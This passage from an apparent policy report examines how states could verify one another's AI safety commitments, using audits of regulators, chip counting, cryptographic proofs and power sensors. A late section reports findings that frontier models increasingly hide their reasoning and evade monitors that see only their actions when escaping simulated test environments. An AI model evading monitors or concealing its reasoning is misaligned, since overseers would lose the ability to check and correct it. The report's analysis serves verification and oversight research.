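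None of those twelve frameworks came from a Chinese company. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has included Chinese developers in its broader AI Safety Index, in which an expert panel grades companies' safety practices. Zhipu AI, a Seoul signatory, received an F in July 2025 and a D in December 2025. The highest grade in each round was a C+. These grades do not measure compliance with the Seoul text, and they rely heavily on what companies disclose, which may put firms that publish little in English at a disadvantage.

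### A pledge that nobody can clearly break

The White House commitments include a general promise of "empowering trust and safety teams", along with supporting research on safety and protecting children and people's privacy. Suppose a company halves its safety team but gives the remaining staff a veto over new releases. It could say that it had empowered the team, and a critic could disagree. To punish the company, a government would have to define "empowering", and the company could fairly reply that it had never agreed to that definition.

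Wang and colleagues had to make such decisions themselves. They gave a company a point for empowering a safety team if it named the team and showed that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection qualified. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Two scorers, working independently from the same rubric in the same language, disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 initial judgments. Officials from rival governments would probably disagree more often, and would have an interest in doing so.

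Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that state a specific goal and the evidence needed to show that a company has met it. For example, a company could promise to give a named testing body access to every new frontier model at least 30 days before release. An official could then establish a breach by comparing the access date with the release date. But a company could satisfy such a rule while giving the testers too little help to find anything. Precise wording also makes agreement harder, since companies may have signed the White House text partly because it demanded so little. Still, a narrow promise is usually more useful to a foreign government than a broad one, because the government can check whether the company kept it.

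### Can imperfect enforcement still deter cheating?

Defenders of export controls argue that a rule can work without stopping every breach, because it makes breaches more expensive. Evidence from chip smuggling gives this some support. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a buyer with a fixed budget gets only half to two-thirds as many. The buyer may also have to do without official technical support.

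Large violations are also easier to catch than small ones. If each shipment had an independent 25 per cent chance of discovery, someone who needed ten shipments would have a 94 per cent chance of having at least one discovered. In practice the chances are not independent, because a smuggler who finds a reliable route will reuse it. But one discovery can also expose earlier shipments along that route.

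Timing is the weakness in this argument. When racing alone had the highest payoff in the earlier game, deterring B took more than a one-in-three chance of catching it in time. Epoch AI's guess that a quarter of smuggled compute has been discovered is a little below that threshold, though its range extends well above it. But the guess includes discoveries made at any time, even after the chips had reached their buyers. A prosecution two years later may deter the next smuggler, but it can't reverse training already done with the chips.

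The value of imperfect enforcement depends on whether the harm grows gradually with each breach. If the aim is to slow China's AI industry, every chip that customs officers stop helps a little, so a rule that some smugglers evade may still be well worth having. Likewise, if nine companies keep a pledge to publish safety tests and a tenth refuses, nine reports are better than none. But if the aim is to prevent anyone from training even one catastrophically dangerous model, stopping nine attempts out of ten could still allow a disaster.

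## Auditing another state's regulator

A government that cannot inspect AI companies abroad can still try to judge the regulator that is supposed to inspect them. States already do this in aviation, banking and nuclear energy, where they depend on one another's regulators. An American who boards a foreign airline's plane in New York relies partly on inspectors in the airline's home country, whom the US government neither employs nor supervises.

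| Field | Standard | Auditor | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, worldwide | Eight elements of safety oversight | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Percentage score | Publication; other states decide what to do |
| Aviation, flights to the US | The same eight elements | US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Category 1 or 2 | Airlines from Category 2 countries cannot add US services |
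| Money laundering | 40 recommendations and 11 outcomes | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and regional partners | Separate ratings for law and effectiveness | Possible place on a public list |
| Nuclear material | Each state's safeguards agreement | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Yearly conclusion, with no score | Possible report to the UN Security Council |

### Grading aviation regulators

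ICAO, a UN agency, has audited states since 1999. Its auditors check whether a country has an aviation law, detailed regulations, a working agency, qualified staff and technical guidance, and whether it licenses operators, monitors them and resolves safety problems. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, the auditors used 790 standard questions in 2022–2024. A country's score is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer, so a country with 420 satisfactory answers out of 600 scores 70 per cent.

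The average score rose from 62.5 per cent in 2014 to 68.7 per cent in 2024. Countries did best on having an aviation law (78 per cent) and worst on resolving safety problems (57 per cent). Over the decade, the five elements that concern setting up a regulator improved by an average of 9.6 points, and the three that concern using it by only 3.7, which suggests that governments find it easier to create a regulator than to get it to act.

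ICAO publishes the scores and warns of a "significant safety concern" when a state's oversight is badly inadequate, but it cannot ground an airline, so other countries decide how to respond. The United States has a strong response. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the agency rates a country's ability to meet ICAO's standards, not that of individual airlines. When the FAA moved Costa Rica to Category 2 in 2019, the country's airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. In April 2025 the FAA had Bangladesh and a group of Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2.

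This penalty falls on every airline in the country, however safe. That is unfair to the safe ones, but it gives them a reason to press their government to hire inspectors. The FAA put Mexico in Category 2 in May 2021 and restored its rating more than two years later, after Mexico had amended its aviation law.

### Rating laws and results separately

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its reviewers rate how well a country's laws and institutions meet 40 recommendations and how well the system achieves 11 outcomes, such as effective supervision of banks.

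The two ratings can differ widely. FATF (2022) found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that only 10 per cent supervised companies effectively. About half had adequate laws to reveal who really owns a company, and 9 per cent got substantial results from them. FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, notes that 96 per cent of states largely or fully comply with the instruction to make money laundering a crime. Yet field experiments show that banks often fail to screen customers as the law requires, and that banks in wealthy countries were among the worst.

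FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" if they have promised to fix those weaknesses, and on a "black list" if they are not cooperating. On 30 October 2026 it removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list and kept Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on the black list (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). Ghosh and Strohecker reported that it also warned Vietnam about slow reform (*FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

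Banks do most of the enforcing of the grey list, because they face extra risk and paperwork when they deal with a listed country. The list itself does not formally restrict any transaction. In a talk at UCLA, the political scientist Julia Morse said the results are payment delays and higher costs.

### Whether audits and lists change behaviour

Listing seems to lead states to pass laws. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listing significantly increased the number of states that made financing terrorism a crime, which Morse attributes to pressure from banks and investors.

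Researchers disagree about how strong the financial pressure from grey-listing is. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that it reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Because banks often learn of a country's problems during the review, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to isolate what happened around the date when FATF published its decision. They found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss was reversed after a country left the list. They also describe several earlier studies that found no consistent effect.

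The threat may work even if the true cost is small. A finance minister who believes that listing will frighten banks away has a reason to pass the law, whether or not the banks would leave. But Lagarda and Verastegui note that their results concern financial pressure and do not show a reduction in money laundering. The best-supported claim is that listing changes which laws governments pass.

The aviation evidence covers more than laws, but it is weaker evidence that audits cause improvement. ICAO compared repeat audits and found that 50 scores had risen, by an average of 21 points, while 39 had fallen, by an average of 15. ICAO takes this as a sign that auditing helps. But the comparison has no control group, and a country with an unusually bad score will tend to do better next time anyway. Nigeria's score rose from 70 per cent in 2023 to 91 per cent in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's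 *Nigeria* (2026), but the increase followed a visit to confirm that it had corrected known faults, not a new audit that might have found others.

### Checking a state's own nuclear accounts

The IAEA relies heavily on each state's own regulator. A country that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state must keep national accounts of its nuclear material and report them to the agency. IAEA inspectors then compare the reports with the operators' records, count and weigh items, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits.

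Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 104.6 kg, the other 0.4 kg is "material unaccounted for", and they have to judge whether measurement error could explain all of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month.

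This system has caught a state submitting false accounts. In 1992 inspectors' samples contradicted North Korea's report of how much plutonium it had separated, and the IAEA took the matter to the Security Council the next year. North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq evaded the system by running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities, and inspectors discovered the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Auditors who check only what a state declares will miss whatever it leaves out, so the IAEA has since sought wider access and made more use of intelligence from member states.

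### How the FAA lost trust over the 737 MAX

The FAA grades other countries' regulators, but it has suffered the worst recent loss of trust of any aviation regulator. Countries that bought Boeing aircraft had long relied on the FAA to check the designs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved each American model for European use, but it examined only selected features itself and accepted the FAA's findings on much of the rest. The FAA delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. An office of about 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 of these employees.

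Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

China's regulator grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March. The FAA told other regulators the same day that the aircraft was airworthy. Britain and EASA grounded it on 12 March, while the FAA maintained that it had no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing satellite data and new evidence from the crash site. By then most other major regulators had done so.

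China was in a trade dispute with the United States at the time, so its decision alone might have looked political. A similar decision by America's allies was much harder to dismiss as political.

Foreign regulators then did more of the certification work themselves. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in September 2019 that his agency would approve Boeing's changes itself rather than leave this to the FAA, and would review other critical parts of the aircraft. A month later, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including China's, reported that the FAA had not adequately understood the software when it certified the aircraft.

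The FAA tried to recover trust by letting foreign experts examine its work and by taking back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX from Boeing. Its head, Stephen Dickson, flew the modified aircraft himself. The flight drew publicity but was weak evidence that the FAA could be trusted, since test pilots had already flown the plane. Congress provided stronger evidence in December 2020, when it passed a law giving the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf.

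The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. EASA waited another ten weeks and added its own conditions. China's regulator approved the aircraft in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

Some trust has returned. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, and EASA adopted the FAA's order. This was an easy test of trust, because no airline in EASA's member states flew that version.

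The case is a warning for AI regulators that rely on companies' own safety documents, as the FAA relied on Boeing's staff. It also shows that foreign regulators need their own expertise and authority to stop relying on another country, as EASA had with its engineers and its power to close European airspace. A government without AI experts could lose confidence in an American or Chinese regulator and have nothing to put in its place. Regulators withdrew their trust in the FAA only after two crashes, and waiting for accidents would be far too late with a model that could cause a catastrophe.

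### A proposal to certify countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system for AI. States would create an International AI Organization to carry out jurisdictional certification, which means certifying a country's regulation rather than individual companies. The organization would check that the country had put an international standard into law and could reliably enforce it.

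National regulators would continue to deal with the companies. Trager and colleagues prefer this to international inspections of laboratories because inspectors might learn and leak how a company builds its models.

One proposal is that a certified country should license the training of large models, the companies that train them and large data centres. Its example thresholds are 10^24 operations for training a model, a hundredth of California's threshold, and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre. Data centres could not serve unlicensed companies and would have to account for the chips they bought.

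Certified countries would enforce the standard by refusing to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) explains that these bans can be part of the standard itself, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would put its own certificate at risk. Punishing a violator usually requires states to coordinate, but this rule would make punishment the default, which states would have to coordinate to avoid.

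Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties linked to trade are much more likely to achieve their aims. They concede that if a few large markets left the system, others might follow, and that software is harder to control than physical goods. For example, a customs officer can stop an aircraft but cannot tell which AI model a foreign engineer used to design a pump.

### A country with six inspectors

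Suppose Velia, an invented country, applies for a certificate. It has one frontier developer and 30 large data centres. Its regulator has only six inspectors, although an excellent law lets it test any model before release, demand any document and fine a company a tenth of its turnover.

Velia is therefore strong in two of the five parts of enforcement capacity, legal powers and penalties, but weak in another, skilled staff. If each inspector works 200 days a year, the regulator has 1,200 working days available. If four new models a year need 100 days each, every data centre needs 40, and licences and incidents take another 200, the total workload is 1,800 days. A third of the work would not get done, which would also leave the regulator short of information.

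A single score could hide weak supervision. If an audit had 60 questions on law and institutions and 40 on supervision, Velia might pass 57 on law and 14 on supervision. Its overall score would be 71 per cent, a little above the world average in aviation. Separate ratings, like those FATF uses, would give it 95 per cent for law and 35 per cent for supervision.

The auditors should also look at real cases, for example by asking for the inspection files on three recent models. A file that contained only the developer's own report would suggest that nobody had checked it.

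The organization could then certify Velia on condition that it filled the gap within a year. Trager and colleagues propose that the organization monitor companies for countries that ask it to, while the home government imposes any penalties. Three borrowed inspectors would cover Velia's missing 600 days. They could start with the data centres, where they would see fewer secrets, and leave Velia's own staff to deal with the developer.

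The less often ineffective regulators pass the audit, the more a certificate should reassure country B, which is deciding whether to restrain its own companies. Suppose B initially gives Velia's regulator a 50 per cent chance of being effective and expects 90 per cent of effective regulators to pass. If the auditors mostly read laws, perhaps 40 per cent of ineffective regulators would pass too. By Bayes' rule, a pass then raises B's estimate to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.20), or about 69 per cent. If the auditors test enforcement and only 10 per cent of ineffective regulators pass, it rises to 90 per cent.

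If B is also 90 per cent sure that Velia's government is sincere, and assumes that only an effective regulator can make companies comply, its confidence in compliance is about 62 per cent after the paper audit and 81 per cent after the practical one. B needed more than two-thirds in the earlier game without verification, so the paper audit would not change its decision.

### Would certification work for AI?

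ICAO's auditors can assess whether a country checks its aircraft properly because governments broadly agree on what makes an aircraft airworthy. Governments do not yet agree on what makes a frontier model safe. Trager and colleagues accept this and propose certification only where states agree enough on minimum standards. States could begin with duties that do not depend on unresolved science, such as licensing large training runs, employing enough qualified staff and keeping records of inspections. Velia would fail some of these today. A certificate based on these duties would show that a model had been tested, but it would not establish that the test could have detected a danger.

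Secrecy makes standards harder to update. If a company learned to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, regulators would want to lower the threshold, but explaining why might help the company's rivals. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization could consider a government's recommended standard without the technical explanation, much as the IAEA receives intelligence without learning the source. They admit that a recommendation without the explanation would be less persuasive.

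A more serious problem is that powerful states could exempt themselves. The proposal excludes AI that a state builds under its own authority for military or intelligence use, so a government could put its most dangerous project outside the system by taking control of it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that existing AI rules often exclude defence and national security, and that governments frequently do not publish the separate rules they use for these areas. The nuclear system similarly favours China and the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states.

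Trade restrictions would also put the least pressure on countries with large markets and their own chips. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the financial harm from grey-listing fell mainly on emerging and developing economies. The 737 MAX is a more hopeful precedent. Boeing needed to sell in Europe and China, so their regulators could put pressure on an American company even when the FAA would not. The EU has some of the same power over AI models sold in Europe.

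Box-ticking is easier to deal with, at least in part. FATF's figures show how many countries pass laws and then neglect them, and Lagarda and Verastegui cite researchers who argue that listing can trap developing countries in superficial compliance. FATF's current round of reviews, which began in late 2025, puts more emphasis on results. An auditor of AI regulators could emphasize results from the start. With the government's consent, it could send the regulator a safety report containing deliberate errors to see whether its staff noticed.

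The pace of existing audits would also be far too slow for AI. In 2022–2024, ICAO completed 36 full audits and postponed ten audits or other activities because states asked it to. At that rate, it would need about 16 years to audit all 193 of its members. FATF and its partners evaluated 120 of 205 jurisdictions between 2013 and the end of 2021.

Few countries have frontier developers, so an AI organization could visit each of those countries every year. A regulator's powers and methods tend to change more slowly than the models it examines, but its staff may change just as fast. If three of Velia's six inspectors took jobs with the developer, Velia's certificate would be out of date within weeks. Certified countries should therefore have to report vacancies and missed inspections as they occur, and lose their certificates if they keep postponing an audit.

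### What has come of the idea

No International AI Organization exists, and no country appears to restrict imports because the seller's home country regulates AI poorly. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set milestones, with states agreeing on the organization's structure within six months. The Bletchley summit, held a few months after they first published the proposal, set no such milestones.

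Researchers have continued to discuss auditing other states' regulators. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites the idea but recommends auditing models and companies' practices through a network of national AI safety institutes. Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, has proposed an AI body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Governments formed a network of safety institutes in 2024, and its members have tested models together, but they do not grade one another's regulators.

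The United States briefly tried something close to the proposed export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into three groups with different access to American AI chips. The rule sorted them mainly by security and alliances, not by how well they regulated AI. The Trump administration scrapped it in May, days before companies had to comply.

The proposal also assumed that the leading AI states would soon regulate frontier models at home. As of December 2026, the United States had no federal licensing system for them that an auditor could certify.

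## Verifying AI development directly

If a country has no regulator that outsiders can certify, outsiders might still be able to check its AI development directly. State B would count state A's chips, measure how they are being used and test the resulting models, instead of judging whether A's own inspectors do this properly.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses three approaches. Oversight-based verification depends on people with access, such as inspectors and whistleblowers. Proof-based verification uses calculations that B can check for itself. Infrastructure-based verification uses devices in or around the chips.

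Suppose A promises that nobody in the country will train a model with more than 10^26 operations unless it passes a safety test. B needs to know that A's declared training runs happened as described, that the test results are genuine, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that A has no hidden ones. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, and think that any one of them could cover all of this if fully developed. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies belong to oversight, while chip security features, network taps and sensors belong to infrastructure. Several layers also need proofs, because a recording of what a chip did is only useful if B can compare it with what A declared.

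| Mechanism | Claim it can check | What the inspector learns | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | A site has the declared number of chips | The site's size and layout | Usable now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any, including that A has no hidden project | Whatever staff disclose | Usable now, reliability unknown |
| Intelligence agencies | Almost any | Whatever the agency can obtain | In use, but hard for others to confirm |
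| Re-running samples of work | A declared training run happened as described | Whether the results match | Needs a computer both sides trust |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A particular model produced a particular result | Only that the claim is true | Too slow for routine use on large models |
| Security features in chips | A chip ran the declared program | A signed record of the program | On sale, but not secure enough against a state |
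| Network taps | Data entering and leaving a site match its declared work | Fingerprints of the data | Designs and software prototypes |
| Power sensors | Chips are not training a model | Electricity use | Single-chip tests and simulations |

### Counting chips

A declares its data centres and the AI chips in each, then inspectors visit to count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that governments could start this immediately if they allowed access. It recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few factories make advanced chips and developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites.

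Counting chips reveals few commercial secrets, but it does not show what the chips are doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools.

The number of chips does limit what A can train in a given time. Suppose each chip runs at 40 per cent of a peak of 10^15 operations a second, as in the earlier estimate for smuggled H100s.

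| Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 290 days |

If inspectors could establish that A had no more than 10,000 chips outside monitored sites, B would know that a secret training run of 10^26 operations would take A more than nine months. Inspections every six months would then give B a chance to find the run before it finished. With 100,000 unmonitored chips, A could complete the run between two monthly inspections.

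The calculation is only as accurate as the chip count, and smuggling has shown how many chips can go missing. B also has to find out what the declared chips are doing, since a large AI power has far more than 100,000 of them.

### Asking the people who know

Interviews and whistleblower programmes can help with all of B's questions, including whether A has a hidden data centre. In interviews, B or an international body questions engineers separately and looks for inconsistencies. Whistleblower programmes let employees report violations through a confidential channel and give them protection or a reward. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting reports to violations of the agreement, so that staff do not have to disclose trade secrets.

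Neither programme needs new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 50 people knew of a secret run and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, B would hear about it nearly two times in three. If only ten people knew, the chance would be less than one in five. A government that threatened informants' families could reduce the chance much further.

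Intelligence agencies can work without A's permission, but their findings are harder to use. An agency that explains how it learned of a violation may lose its source, but other countries have little reason to believe an accusation without evidence.

Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations to check safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. A foreign government could learn much more from this than from a published safety framework, but Anthropic would be admitting the evaluators voluntarily. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that developers' reports about themselves do not replace external oversight.

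### Proving what a computer did

B can check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model and records the code and data used between them. It immediately gives B a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short string that would change if anyone altered the file. Later, B picks some stretches of training at random, and a trusted computer re-runs them and compares each result with the next saved snapshot.

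Random sampling limits the work required. If 5 per cent of the stretches were false, checking 60 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false stretch. The inspectors would need to see only whether the results matched, not the model itself.

The difficulty is finding a computer that both sides trust. A would worry that it might leak the model, and B would worry that it might hide a mismatch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this requirement "a tall order". A more recent design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the early creation of superintelligence, would do the checking on equipment not connected to any outside network (*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*). Different chips can also give slightly different results for the same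 calculation, so the comparison must allow for small differences without allowing enough to hide cheating.

"Compute accounting" extends this method to a whole data centre. The operator logs every job and the chip-hours it used, B verifies a sample, and both sides work out whether the unverified hours would be enough for a violation. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on the chips in the example. A site with 100,000 chips provides 876 million chip-hours a year, so B would have to verify more than 92 per cent of them to rule out such a run.

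That is demanding but may be possible. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log their work in this way to show how much compute they spend on making AI more capable. They consider their basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. At the site with 100,000 chips, an error of that size could hide 7.6 × 10^25 operations a year, just below 10^26 but far above 10^25.

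Cryptography offers a way to avoid the trusted computer. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. A developer could commit to a model by publishing its fingerprint, run a safety test on it, and attach a proof that the results came from that model. B could check the proof without seeing the model's weights. Dong's commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that modern cryptography can already support this kind of verification.

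Verifying AI development directly is possible in principle, but it is still slow. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) describe proofs that take hundreds of seconds for a single query, which would be tolerable for a few test questions but far too slow for a model with millions of users. They propose a lighter method based on sampling. They also describe a protocol in which two competing servers perform the same calculation and, if they disagree, a referee narrows the dispute down to a single step, which would take about 30 rounds for a calculation with a billion steps. Rivals seem well suited to run the two servers, but both would need the model, which a developer wants to keep from its rivals.

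Participants at *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, discussed zero-knowledge proofs alongside re-running and sensors. Producing these proofs takes fewer resources than before, but a proof covering the whole training of a frontier model is still a research goal.

### Devices in chips and data centres

Some AI chips can already block unapproved software from starting, run a program in a protected area of memory, and sign a record of what they ran. These features could let B test A's model on A's premises. Both governments would approve the test program, the chip would keep the model and the questions secret, and each side would see only the agreed result.

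The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that recent Nvidia chips, including the H100, can do this for work of low sensitivity and at limited scale, but a frontier model is among the most sensitive things a company owns. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin for error, but the security problems are severe. China would have to trust an American chip, or the United States a Chinese one. Older chips might also need replacing.

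Network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, avoid some of this because engineers can add them to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a tap where a data centre connects to the outside world, to fingerprint and timestamp all traffic in both directions. B can later choose some of this traffic and require the operator to show which declared work produced it. The fingerprints alone would not show B what the messages contained. The design leaves the search for hidden data centres to other methods.

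No country appears to have installed such taps for an international agreement. Naci Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* says that engineers still need to find out whether they can manufacture enough of the hardware, and recommends starting with a demonstration at a site that only does inference (running finished models for users). Amodo Design, a firm building such hardware, classed only four of the 17 necessary lines of engineering work as active, according to a second-hand account in *Fides*, an open-source test project.

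Another option is to make a forbidden run impractical. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering questions in text sends out very little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests capping the data flowing in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still serve customers but would be little use in a larger training run. Inspectors would need physical access to enforce the cap, but not access to any code. This is one of the more promising ideas for an early agreement, partly because it reveals so little to inspectors.

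### Telling training from other work by its power use

The most encouraging recent tests involve power use. Training repeats the same cycle of calculation and communication, usually about once a second, which gives its power use a more regular pattern than that of inference.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing to a chip and used it to distinguish training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. Their method learned from labelled examples of training, so it was less reliable when training was disguised in ways that the examples did not include.

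Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the reverse. He clamped a sensor to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and gave the detection software examples only of permitted work, so that anything unfamiliar would raise an alarm. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training he had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, half of them within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

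These results are excellent, but they come from a small experiment. The model had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards, and nobody adjusted the disguises to defeat this detector. The method also requires an accurate recording of permitted work. Inspectors who omit a permitted kind of work by mistake will usually notice, because the monitor will raise constant alarms. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss training without any sign of trouble, so B would have to supervise the recording closely.

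Measuring every chip would be impractical in a large data centre. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single power meter for a whole site. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise they found hid training in most five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87 per cent of runs. In small-scale training, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much compute.

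This reduces what a hidden project can achieve with a given number of chips. But the power readings came from a model of a data centre, and other machinery whose power use has a similar rhythm could trigger the alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a check every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day at each site. Judging a whole day of readings at a time reduced the rate to 0.1 per cent, or one false alarm every ten days across 100 sites. Someone would still have to visit the site after each alarm to find out what had happened.

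*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicted that it would be difficult to identify training from power use if a state was determined to hide it. The new tests are grounds for more optimism, but they do not refute that prediction, since no state has tried to beat the sensors. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. By contrast, an Oxford report led by Ben Harack, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would need major investment. The two views are compatible if the early agreements are modest and allow on-site inspectors.

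### When dangerous models need less compute

Most of these methods assume that a dangerous model needs a very large training run. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Public estimates had usually been too high.

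A perfectly enforced limit of 10^26 would therefore not have stopped those models. A lower limit would cover more of them but would be harder to verify. At 10^25, a project with 10,000 chips would reach the limit in 29 days instead of 290, and one with 1,000 chips becomes a serious concern. A tenfold gain in efficiency helps a hidden project as much as ten times the chips would.

Anthropic proposes lowering the threshold to 10^25. Sam McCandlish, another of its founders, said the company had recommended this since June, and that reliance on 10^26 had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). He also wants rules to account for what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws based on the scale of initial training would work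 less well as companies found other ways to improve their models, such as letting them reason for longer before answering.

People disagree about how bad this is for compute-based agreements. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), called it "really bad news" for most of the proposed ones. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more compute. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Because research requires many experiments as well as the final training run, a limit on chips would probably still slow developers, but it cannot guarantee that every model below the limit is safe.

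One alternative is to limit a model's "pretraining loss", which measures how well it predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that companies could agree not to pass certain levels until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan likes the measure but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Verifying loss would also be more intrusive than counting chips, which B can do from the aisle of a data centre, because B would need to test the model itself.

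Testing a model is becoming less informative too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their written reasoning shows. When told to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than the institute expected.

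This undermines promises about how a model behaves, but not chip counts or power meter readings, which don't depend on what the model writes. B could confirm that A's developer ran an agreed monitor on an agreed model and still not know whether the monitor would have caught dangerous behaviour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, similarly find that the capabilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure. Kaplan's disclosure gives governments a reason to rely more on testing models and less on counting operations, while the tests are becoming less reliable.

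### The conflict between transparency and security

A state may refuse inspections even if it intends to comply with an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough about a state's weapons to prove that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. If no form of monitoring can do both, the two sides will not reach an agreement, even when both would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in the great-power rivalry between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in the inspections of Iraq after 1991.

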